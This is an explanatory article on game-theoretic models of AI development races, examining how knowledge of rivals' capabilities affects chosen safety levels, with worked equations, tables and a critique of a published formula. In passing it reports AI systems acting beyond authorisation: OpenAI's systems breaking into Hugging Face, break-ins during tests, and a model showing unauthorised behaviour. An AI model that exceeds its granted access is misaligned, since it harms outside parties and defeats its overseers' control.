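# Gathering information about rivals' capabilities in an AI race

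## The decision: setting a deployment limit without knowing the rival's position

In a technology race, companies or states each try to be first to build or use a new technology. When the technology is dangerous as well as valuable, each racer has to decide how cautious it can be without falling behind. The answer depends on how far its rivals have come, which it can usually only estimate. Racers therefore gather information about one another by reading publications, testing released products, counting factories and computer chips, and spying. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of how this information affects a race, several of them with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind.

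Anthropic faced a decision of this kind in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved the start of training for its next model from November to January so that staff could improve security and alignment (making a system behave as people intend). Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading US companies, and six to twelve months generally separate US from Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about a ninth of a twelve-month one. Amodei ruled out stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026),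 in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at its tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour, and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

Each company could have gone ahead with weaker safeguards. Whether waiting was better depends partly on what its competitors were running internally at the time.

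### Why caution costs speed, and why a lead helps

Safety work and capability work draw on the same people, machines and time. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, most of them from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security projects, and then began moving more than a hundred others. Laboratories must also divide their computing power between the two kinds of work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to follow a laboratory from the automation of AI programming to systems that outdo human scientists in every field. A laboratory that gives half its computing power to capability research gets there in 18 months, while one that gives a quarter takes 22.1 months. The extra four months give safety researchers more time, and under Gan's assumptions a year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage to about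 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates of any real laboratory's risk. Delay does not reduce danger under every assumption, because the systems a laboratory already has stay dangerous while it waits.

A racer that hurries and causes an accident does not bear all of the harm. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, including people outside the race. On a far smaller scale, OpenAI's systems broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Gan works out that when there are three laboratories and a catastrophe would destroy the prospects of all of them, each one weighs only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

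A leader can give up some of its lead for safety and still arrive first, but a racer level with its rival has no lead to give up. In one version of this, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the leading firm races until it is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The firm behind keeps racing throughout.

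There is limited experimental evidence that position matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. However, the researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis after their preregistered hypotheses had failed, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest regressions (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not test how people treat a shared disaster.

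### The terms, and a worked example

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the trade-off in an AI race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later added luck to the model. Most of the vocabulary comes from these two papers.

*Capability* is how far an actor's technology has advanced, before the actor gives anything up for safety. A laboratory is more capable than another if its best system can do a week of an engineer's work and the other's can do only a day's, even if neither has released anything. The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between the leader and the actor behind it. In the models it is a number, but people in the industry tend to describe it in months. If a rival reaches in June what the leader reached in March, the gap is three months.

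A *deployment limit* is the restriction an actor puts on what it releases or uses, and when. One example, from Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, is Anthropic's new rule that it will wait 14 days before it uses a freshly trained system to research future ones. In the models a single number, the *safety level*, stands in for all such limits. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the probability that the actor's technology works without disaster, so a safety level of 0.85 means a 15 percent chance of disaster if that actor wins. Safety has a price in speed, and the models charge it in the simplest way possible:

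performance in the race = capability − safety level

*Enmity* is how much an actor loses when a rival wins safely instead of itself, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have run smaller risks in building the atomic bomb had its competitor been Britain and not Germany. If a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, an actor's expected payoff is

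(chance of winning × own safety level) + (chance of losing × rival's safety level × (1 − enmity))

*Decisiveness* is how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. Luck matters a great deal when decisiveness is low. Soviet physicists, for instance, were behind in the nuclear race, yet they discovered before Enrico Fermi put it to use that graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator; as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount in a plain-language summary of their work, the Soviets then failed to apply the discovery. The formula is

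chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead in performance))

A lead of 0.1 gives a 50 percent chance of winning at decisiveness 0, 62 percent at 5, 73 percent at 10 and 99 percent at 50.

An *information regime* describes what each actor knows about its own and its rivals' capabilities. Under *no information*, actors know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because research groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Under *private information*, each actor knows only its own capability, as when the Soviet Union developed biological weapons in closed cities that most maps left out. Under *public information*, every actor knows every capability, as when the United States and the Soviet Union revealed their capabilities to each other by testing hydrogen bombs in 1952 and 1953.

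An example with invented numbers shows why the rival's position matters. An actor with capability 1.4 can release now at safety level 0.8 or wait and release at 1.0. Its rival has a safety level of 0.6 and a capability of either 1.1 (close behind) or 0.8 (far behind). Enmity is 0.9. The table gives the actor's expected payoff.

| Choice | Rival close behind | Rival far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, higher performance always wins | 0.80 | 0.80 |
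| Wait, higher performance always wins | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Release now, decisiveness 5 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Wait, decisiveness 5 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

At both levels of decisiveness, the actor does better to wait if the rival is distant and to release now if it is close. When the higher performance always wins, releasing now is the better choice if the actor thinks the chance of a close rival is above 21 percent. At even odds it therefore releases, and if the rival turns out to be far behind, it has taken a one-in-five risk of disaster when it could have waited and still won. Lowering enmity to 0.1 raises the threshold from 21 to 43 percent, so the actor waits in more cases. A wrong guess matters less when luck helps decide the winner. By waiting against a close rival, the actor loses 0.74 when the higher performance always wins, but only about 0.11 at decisiveness 5.

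The example holds the rival's safety level fixed. A real rival adjusts its level based on its own guess about the actor, and most of the difficulty in the theory comes from that adjustment.

### What a single safety number leaves out

A number between 0 and 1 only crudely represents what Anthropic or OpenAI decided in 2026, partly because the choice may not be a matter of degree. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give states only two options, a pause at safety level 1 and a race at 0.85, because they think governments decide this way.

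The single number also combines how fast an actor goes with how carefully it works, which Gan treats separately. In his main scenario, three racing laboratories face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 53.6 percent if every laboratory has to put a quarter of its computing power into safety research, and to 4.1 percent if a common rule limits the share that goes to capability research. The exact values depend on his assumptions, but two policies that both sound like "more safety" can have very different effects.

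Real deployment limits also change over time. Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. In the two basic models, each actor chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and resume at any moment, and in their model a system that is ahead of safety research continues to create risk during a pause.

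The most important simplification for AI is probably the assumption that disaster can happen only when the winner uses its technology. Several of the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened during tests, so a restriction on public release would not have prevented them. A limit on release also doesn't restrict *internal capability*, meaning what developers' unreleased systems can do, unless it covers internal use as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly relax the assumption about the winner in an extension where the loser's safety level also matters, and find that the race becomes more dangerous.

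In the models, an actor chooses its exact probability of disaster, but real developers have to guess theirs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The models are better guides to the direction of a factor's effect than to how cautious anyone should be, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

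### Learning about a rival, stealing from it and checking its promises

The subject here is learning how capable a rival is, which changes an actor's estimate but not either side's capability. Discussions of espionage and transparency often confuse this with theft and verification, which affect a race differently. Stealing what makes a rival capable raises the thief's own capability, and so narrows or reverses the gap. Verification means checking whether a rival is keeping a promise, such as a promise to pause a training run.

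Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. That gain came from American knowledge, which a report that the Americans were two years ahead would not have supplied. For AI, the most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because a copy of the weights is in effect a copy of the model. Gan makes a similar distinction about voluntary openness. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, whereas monitoring how much computing power goes to safety makes no findings public.

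In practice, measuring a rival's capabilities overlaps with stealing its technology and with checking agreements. A spy with access to a laboratory's code can judge the laboratory's progress and also steal the code, and checking an agreement not to build systems above some level of capability requires measuring capability. Security measures against theft can also hide a laboratory's progress. Barnett and Scher (2025) discuss this problem in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, where they consider a world in which states restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Security there would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress. The range that meets both requirements may be narrow, and they leave open whether real projects would fall within it.

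### Four questions

In the worked example, knowing the rival's position would have kept the leader from taking a needless risk. But Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can also increase the shared risk of disaster. This is an example of an *information hazard*, a harm that comes from true information becoming known.

An estimate of the rival's position, however accurate, is valuable for this decision only if it would change the actor's deployment limit. Even then, its value has to justify what the actor gives up to get it.

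Rivals may not reveal their true capabilities. A leader may want to show its strength so that others give up, or hide it so that they do not speed up, and a laggard may have reason to bluff.

Knowledge of a rival's position can go out of date, because rivals keep advancing and outsiders see each advance only after some delay. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can hide new capabilities before deploying them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for the two firms to sustain a slower pace.

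## How knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous

In the worked example above, the rival's safety level was fixed, and the leader did better if it knew how far behind the rival was. In a real race, both sides adjust their safety levels. Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race in which every racer chooses its safety level in response to the others, and found that racers who know one another's capabilities often take bigger risks than racers who don't. They first published the model as a technical report in 2013, then in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

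### The model

Each team draws a capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ (mu) equally likely, and then picks its safety level. As before, performance is capability minus safety level, and a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if a rival wins safely, where η (eta) is enmity, and 0 if there is a disaster. The team with the highest performance always wins, and only the winner uses its technology.

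Complete safety always lowers a team's performance by one unit, so μ shows how much capabilities can differ relative to that loss. At μ = 2, the strongest possible team is two units more capable than the weakest possible team. When μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, and whichever team takes the bigger risk wins. In equilibrium, the teams then take no precautions.

An equilibrium here is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

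### What two teams do

**No information.** Neither team knows any capability, including its own, so both choose the same safety level *s* and each wins half the time. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Turning a loss into a win is worth ηs, because the team now gets s instead of (1 − η)s, so the cut gains it εηs/μ. The cost is ε/2, since the team wins half the time and the disaster risk is then ε higher. Gain and cost balance at

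s = μ / 2η, or 1 if that is above 1.

**Private information.** A team that knows its own capability *x* can choose a different safety level for each value of x. In equilibrium the more capable team still performs better, so a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ, and a small cut in safety costs it εx/μ. The gain depends on how tightly performances bunch together. If safety rises with capability at some rate *a*, performance rises only at the rate 1 − a, and a cut of ε lifts the team past rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − a) higher than its own. This adds ε/((1 − a)μ) to its chance of winning. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives ηs = (1 − a)x, and substituting s = ax gives a = 1/(1 + η). So

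s = x / (1 + η), or 1 if that is above 1.

At enmity 0.9, a team with capability 1 chooses a safety level of 0.53, and only teams with capability 1.9 or more are completely safe.

**Public information.** Both teams know the capability gap, Δ (delta). The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the laggard to overtake. If the leader's safety level is s, a laggard that accepts defeat gets (1 − η)s. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is also the most it could then expect to get. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − η)s, which means that s can be at most Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses

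s = Δ / η, or 1 if that is above 1.

In the worked example, where enmity was 0.9, the leader's best choice was to release at safety level 0.8 against the close rival (a gap of 0.3) and at 1.0 against the distant one (a gap of 0.6). Once the rival can respond, it can beat either choice by releasing at a lower safety level. If the leader stays at 0.8 against the close rival, the rival can win by going just below 0.5. Winning this way is worth almost 0.5 to the rival, while losing is worth 0.08, and the leader is left with about 0.05. To hold its position with a gap of 0.3, the leader has to drop to 0.33, which means a two-in-three chance of disaster. Even with a gap of 0.6, it has to drop to 0.67.

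In this equilibrium the laggard's safety level is very low. Emery-Xu and colleagues give it as (1 − η) times the leader's, or 0.033 in the close case, which makes the two performances exactly equal (the leader has to win ties for the equilibrium to work). This recklessness stops the leader from becoming any safer. It doesn't hurt the laggard, which never uses its technology, but the laggard has no positive reason for it either, since it would lose and get the same payoff if it were more careful. There is still some reason to take the equilibrium seriously, because Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races with a little luck in them converge on these same strategies as the luck disappears.

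### How much risk each regime produces

The overall disaster risk is the winner's risk averaged over the capabilities the teams might draw. Under private information, the winner's capability x has probability density 2x/μ². Under public information, the gap Δ between the two teams' capabilities has density 2(μ − Δ)/μ², so small gaps are more common than large ones. The table shows the result for two teams with enmity 0.9.

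| Information regime | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster risk at μ = 2 | Disaster risk at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ / 2η | 0% | 1 − 1/1.8 = 44% |
| Private | x / (1 + η) | 1.9² / 12 = 30% | 1 − 2/5.7 = 65% |
| Public | Δ / η | 0.45 − 0.0675 = 38% | 0.9 − 0.27 = 63% |

The teams also lose from knowing more. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and gives each team's expected payoff before anyone knows who is ahead. With two teams and enmity 0.9, this payoff is 0.55 times the chance of avoiding disaster. At μ = 2, it is 0.55 with no information, 0.38 with private information and 0.34 with public information.

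Ignorance is safest mainly because weak teams tend to cut safety when they learn that they are weak. They know they will rarely win and get to use their technology, so they have little to lose by taking the risk. A team that doesn't know where it ranks expects to win half the time and is more careful.

The comparison between private and public information is less clear-cut, because they are dangerous in different races. Under private information, the outcome is risky when the winner is weak, which happens only if both teams are weak, while under public information it is risky when the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. At μ = 2, the winner's safety level is below 0.5 in about 40 percent of races under public information and 23 percent under private information. At μ = 1, nearly every team is weak by this standard, and the figures are 70 percent under public information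 and 90 percent under private information.

As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues show that, for large μ, the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/μ² when capabilities are private, but only in proportion to 1/μ when they are public. At μ = 10, the risk is 1.2 percent with private capabilities and 8.7 percent with public ones, so public knowledge makes the race about seven times as dangerous, though the risk is low to begin with.

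With enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the riskier regime once μ exceeds about 1.44. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a condition that would put this threshold at 2.84, but that seems to be a mistake. Under the 2013 formulas, public information is already riskier at μ = 2, and the printed condition has a cube where those formulas give a square.

The 2013 report's summary, that danger increases "the more teams know about each others' capabilities (and about their own)", is therefore too strong. In this model, learning their own capabilities never makes the teams safer, but learning each other's as well can raise or lower the risk. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the report that public information can be safer than private when μ and enmity are both low. But public information can be safer at any enmity below the maximum of 1, including 0.9, though never at 1 itself.

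For AI developers today, the relevant comparison is probably between private and public information, because a company that can test its own systems knows at least something about its own capability and can't unlearn it.

### Cheaper safety, lower enmity and more teams

The two columns of the table can also be read as showing the effect of reducing the performance lost to safety. If full safety reduced performance by half as much, differences in capability would be twice as large relative to that loss, which is the same as moving from μ = 1 to μ = 2. Risk falls in every regime, but public information goes from being slightly safer than private to clearly more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues think there is little anyone can do about μ, since the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

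Safety may reduce capability less than the model implies. In comments included in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability simply trade off. Customers might reward careful companies, and systems that work closely with people might need safety work to be useful at all. He thought this kind of model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and valued it mostly for testing assumptions and prompting richer models.

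Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three regimes. The next table repeats the two-team results, then shows the results with enmity lowered to 0.5, then with the number of teams raised to five.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
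| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 78% | 82% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2 | 56% | 64% | 64% |

At μ = 1, lower enmity reduces risk much more when capabilities are public. With enmity at only 0.1, the risk is 10 percent when capabilities are public but still 39 percent when they are private. The private risk stays high, even though the teams hardly mind losing, because their performances are close together. Capabilities range from 0 to 1, but equilibrium performances range only from 0 to 0.09, so a team that adds a little caution may lose to a much weaker rival, and weaker rivals take larger risks. When the gap is public, the leader can see how cautious it can be and still win.

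Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bova and colleagues examine a more specific proposal, a "windfall clause", under which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The winner keeps less, so a loser has less to envy. Suppose every company pledges half, and regards a donation to the chosen causes as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Under their formula, enmity of 0.9 then has the same effect as enmity of 0.5. With two companies at μ = 1 and public capabilities, the disaster risk falls from 63 to 42 percent, and each company's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.39 even after the donations. Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to back out after learning who is ahead. The calculation assumes that every company joins and that the winner pays, which could be hard to enforce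 against a company that had just become extremely powerful.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous under public information, because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams alone. It also raises the risk under no information, unless μ is high enough to keep every team completely safe. Under private information, the effect depends on μ. At enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8 to 17 percent when μ is 3, but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent when μ is 5. Only weak teams take risks in that regime, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Except in very specific situations, Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting teams up on these grounds, and the divided teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

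They would encourage teams to share information about their capabilities when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, so hiding capabilities might raise enmity and undo some of its own benefit.

### Does the result depend on winner-take-all?

The public-information result depends on a sudden jump in the payoffs. When two teams are level, the smallest cut in safety turns an even chance of winning into a certain win. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), written partly with Nuño Sempere, explains that this produces extreme behaviour because the cut gains a team a lot while adding almost nothing to the risk of disaster.

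The post replaces the cliff with a smooth chance of winning and derives a test for whether a racer should move resources from safety to capability. It should do so only if

(proportional fall in the chance of safety) / (proportional rise in the chance of winning) < proportional loss if the rival wins.

When the two racers are equally safe, the right-hand side is simply enmity. Suppose two evenly matched racers each have a safety level of 0.8 and enmity of 0.9. If cutting safety by 10 percent, to 0.72, raises a racer's chance of winning by 8 percent, from 50 to 54 percent, the ratio is 10/8, or 1.25. That is higher than 0.9, so the cut isn't worth making. If a 1 percent cut raises the chance just as much, the ratio is about 0.13 and the racer should make it. In the 2013 model, an arbitrarily small cut takes an evenly matched racer from an even chance to certain victory, so the ratio is practically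 zero and the racer benefits from cutting safety at any enmity above zero.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, argued in a comment on it that if the danger comes from the cliff, not knowing a rival's exact capability should make the race safer by blurring the cliff. But he thought real races mostly have no cliff, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of the value. He concluded that a bit more information about rivals is probably not a problem.

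Of his two reasons, only uncertainty about who wins removes the cliff in the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who call it a strong assumption that the best performer is certain to win, later found that public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge when luck matters enough. The other reason, value for the runner-up, lowers enmity, which makes the cliff smaller. At μ = 2 and enmity 0.5, the public regime is still more dangerous than the private one, with a risk of 23 percent compared with 19 percent.

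The objection defeats the general claim that knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but it doesn't show that two hostile racers can safely learn that they are almost level. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the chance of winning changes gradually with the size of the lead and the weaker state always has some chance, yet racing is still hardest to avoid near parity. Each state chooses between pausing and racing at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and weighs a catastrophe as some multiple of the value of a safe win. If luck is set at a level equivalent to a decisiveness of 10 and the loser gets nothing, their formulas imply that two exactly level states both race whenever the multiple is below about 1.6, and that mutual racing remains a possible stable outcome until the multiple reaches about 8.9. With the same settings, a state with a lead of 0.2 has an 88 percent chance of winning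 when both make the same choice. It prefers to pause, whatever the other does, when the multiple is above about 1.4, though the laggard may well keep racing.

These results hold when both states know the gap, so they don't show how the same states would act if they were unsure of it. Roussel and colleagues conjecture, citing Armstrong and colleagues in support, that more uncertainty about the gap would make a mutual pause stable in more cases. They have not yet added that uncertainty to their model, and the 2013 formulas alone can't settle the question, because hiding the gap sometimes raises the risk in those formulas.

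## When public knowledge makes a race safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the 2013 model in a *Journal of Conflict Resolution* article (online 2023, print 2024). They conclude that a race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless the race is highly decisive. Their account of how luck and knowledge affect racers is persuasive. However, their comparison of private and public knowledge seems to rest on a faulty formula, and when enmity is high, the race may be safer if capabilities are private.

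### How luck changes the reward for taking risks

In the formula given earlier for the chance of winning, decisiveness (m) sets how much a small lead in performance raises that chance. At m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.3 gives 57 percent. At m = 10, the same leads give 73 and 95 percent.

Decisiveness therefore determines whether cutting safety is worthwhile. Suppose two equally capable rivals both have a safety level of 0.8, with enmity at 0.9, and each expects a payoff of 0.44. If one cuts its safety to 0.7, its expected payoff falls to 0.41 when decisiveness (m) is 1 but rises to 0.53 when m is 10.

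The level at which rivals stop cutting is easy to work out when they are equally capable. Suppose a racer with a chance P of winning cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. This costs it εP, because its technology is now riskier whenever it wins. In return, its chance of winning rises by εmP(1 − P). If both rivals have safety level s, each has an even chance, and turning a loss into a win is worth ηs. Cost and gain balance at

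s = 2 / (mη), or 1 if that is above 1.

When enmity is 0.9, equally capable rivals choose a safety level of 0.22 if decisiveness (m) is 10 and 0.44 if it is 5. They choose complete safety if m is 2.2 or less. When enmity is 0.2, they choose complete safety even if m is 10. In the 2013 model, m is infinite and safety falls to zero. If m times enmity is 1 or less, nobody gains by being the first to abandon complete safety, whatever the racers know about one another.

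Luck has a similar effect in Roussel and colleagues' model. When decisiveness is 10, two equally capable states can get stuck in a mutual race only if they consider a catastrophe less than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Lowering decisiveness to 5, which gives luck a larger role, reduces that limit to about 2.2 times.

The decisiveness of a real race is hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when developers still have to search widely for something that works. They suggest judging it by how confident developers are about the remaining steps. In their plain-language summary, they note that leading AI laboratories published capability results while still investing in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. This is weak evidence for low decisiveness, because the laboratories may not have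 been very hostile to one another, or may not yet have thought their systems were dangerous.

### Two opposite effects of learning the gap

When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and increase safety, or that they are close and cut it. For example, in a race where the higher performer always wins, a state with capability 1.2 and enmity 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.63 if it knows only its own capability. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.3, it can be completely safe. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.1, it cuts its safety level to 0.11.

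Luck weakens both effects. The table shows the disaster risk when both rivals know the gap and enmity is 0.9. There is no simple formula for unequal rivals, so the figures for m = 5 and m = 10 come from solving numerically for the two rivals' choices.

| Capability gap | m = 5 | m = 10 | Higher performance always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 45% | 33% |
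| 0.9 | 15% | 18% | 0% |

Close races become much safer as luck matters more, because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees a win. Distant races become more dangerous than they were when the winner was certain, because the laggard still takes large risks and now sometimes wins. With a gap of 0.9 and m = 5, the leader's safety level is 0.99 and the laggard's is 0.35. The laggard wins about one race in five, and those wins account for nearly all of the 15 percent risk.

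### The published comparison

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race in which no state knows any capability is never riskier than one in which each state knows its own. When μ (the maximum capability) is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, their formula for no information gives a disaster risk of 20 percent if the higher performance always wins, 11 percent at m = 10 and 1 percent at m = 5.

The main result concerns the other two regimes, private and public knowledge. In a simulation with the same μ and enmity, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as a limit on the 2013 finding that knowing a rival's capability can be harmful.

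Their explanation starts from a race with almost no luck. Two states that know the gap then end up with nearly equal performances, as in the 2013 model. At that point, a small gain in performance raises the chance of winning at a rate of m/4, so halving decisiveness halves the reward for cutting safety, and both states become much more careful. When capabilities are private, performances are usually further apart, and a little luck rarely changes who wins. States therefore have less reason to change their safety levels, and the risk falls more slowly.

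For races without luck, the 2013 formulas also give the correct threshold at other levels of enmity. If μ is at least 1 + η, the disaster risk is (1 + η)²/3μ² under private information and η/μ − η²/3μ² under public information. Public information is therefore riskier when

μ > ((1 + η)² + η²) / 3η.

When enmity is 0.5, the threshold is 1.67. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a mistaken condition in both the working paper and the journal version, and it would put the threshold at 2.42.

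When enmity is above about 0.62, the two risks are already equal at some μ below 1 + η, where the private risk follows a different formula. At enmity 0.9, they are equal at μ = 1.44, the value used in the simulation. The extra risk from public knowledge therefore eventually disappears as m rises above 6 in that simulation, rather than continually increasing, and the working paper's graph marks the two risks as equal in the limit.

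### A problem with the private-information formula

A more serious problem affects the threshold of 6 itself. For a state with capability x that knows only its own capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the safety level as

s(x) = ∫F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η, or 1 if that is above 1,

where the integral runs over all values of c up to x, and F is the probability distribution of a rival's capability *with luck added*. This treats luck as if it were part of the rival's capability when the rival chooses its safety level. In the contest they describe, luck comes in afterwards and acts on performance.

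The difference matters because stronger states use part of their advantage for safety, which brings performances closer together. At μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, two states' capabilities differ by 0.48 on average. If the state with the higher performance always wins, their performances differ by only 0.23 in the private equilibrium. Luck can overcome this smaller gap much more easily, so the formula understates how much luck reduces the reward for cutting safety.

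The published ranking can't hold for every m below 6. One counterexample has m at 1.5, with μ still at 1.44 and enmity still at 0.9. If every state is completely safe, the weakest possible state, with capability 0, expects a payoff of 0.343 when it doesn't know its rival's capability. It would expect only 0.335 if it cut its safety to 0.85. Stronger states have even less reason to cut, so complete safety is an equilibrium with no risk of disaster. But if the weakest state learns that its rival's capability is 1.4, it expects 0.198 from staying completely safe and 0.200 from cutting to 0.85. It therefore cuts, so revealing capabilities creates a small risk of disaster.

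A weak state is more careful when it doesn't know the gap in capabilities, because its rival might be equally weak. It would then have a good chance of winning, and an unsafe technology would deprive it of the benefits. Once the state knows that its rival is far ahead, it has much less to lose by taking risks with safety.

Solving the contest as described, with luck acting on performance, gives approximately these disaster risks at μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9:

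| Decisiveness | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1% | 31% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 44% | 52% |
| Higher performance always wins | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Public knowledge is riskier at both m = 5 and m = 10. Unlike the article, this recalculation has not been peer reviewed, so someone should check both before relying on either. But the case at m = 1.5 takes only a few lines of arithmetic and is enough to show that luck doesn't always make openness safer.

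Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend public knowledge at least for the early, uncertain stages of a technology. If the recalculation is right, that advice is too general. When luck dominates, the race is safe under every regime, so knowledge of rivals makes little difference. When enmity is high and luck matters only moderately, revealing capabilities may increase the risk. The strongest argument for openness is still the one from the 2013 model, where capabilities vary little and enmity is low.

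### When the loser can also cause a disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the basic model by making overall safety a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The winner's level has weight γ (gamma), between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's has weight 1 − γ. When γ = 1, only the winner's level matters, as in the basic model, and when γ = 0.5, both levels matter equally.

Giving the loser more weight makes the race more dangerous, because each state's own safety reduces its performance as much as before, but the state gets less of the benefit. If neither state knows any capability, the safety level they would otherwise choose is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η). With equal weights and enmity 0.9, this factor is 0.55, which raises the disaster risk from 1 percent to 46 percent at μ = 1.44 and m = 5. For two states that know they are equally capable, the risk rises from 56 to 76 percent.

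A smaller effect also works in the other direction. When enmity is below its maximum, weak states become more careful because their technology can now cause a disaster even if they lose. The most dangerous states are then moderately strong ones, which are also more likely to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to highly capable actors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

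A weighted average of the states' safety levels probably understates the danger when each state runs its own risky tests. If two states each have a safety level of 0.8, the average is 0.8. But if each could cause a disaster independently, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether would be 0.64.

How much states value avoiding disaster also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may mind a disaster more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy chooses a lower safety level when it faces a less careful autocracy than when it faces another democracy.

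### Laggards that can wait or deploy early

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their model. It fixes in advance what states know about each other's capabilities, although real states can disclose their capabilities or spy on rivals. It also assumes that both states know how decisive the race is. A state that thought luck mattered a lot might still cut its safety if it believed its rival saw the race as highly decisive. And states in the model choose only once, so they can't wait to see how the race develops.

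*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines a race in which states can wait. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, which its rival can see. In every period it either waits or tries to deploy a version of the technology, and it may then advance to the next level by chance. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one it understands better and can use more safely. At the third level, the technology is completely safe and effective. A disaster is worse for both states than losing.

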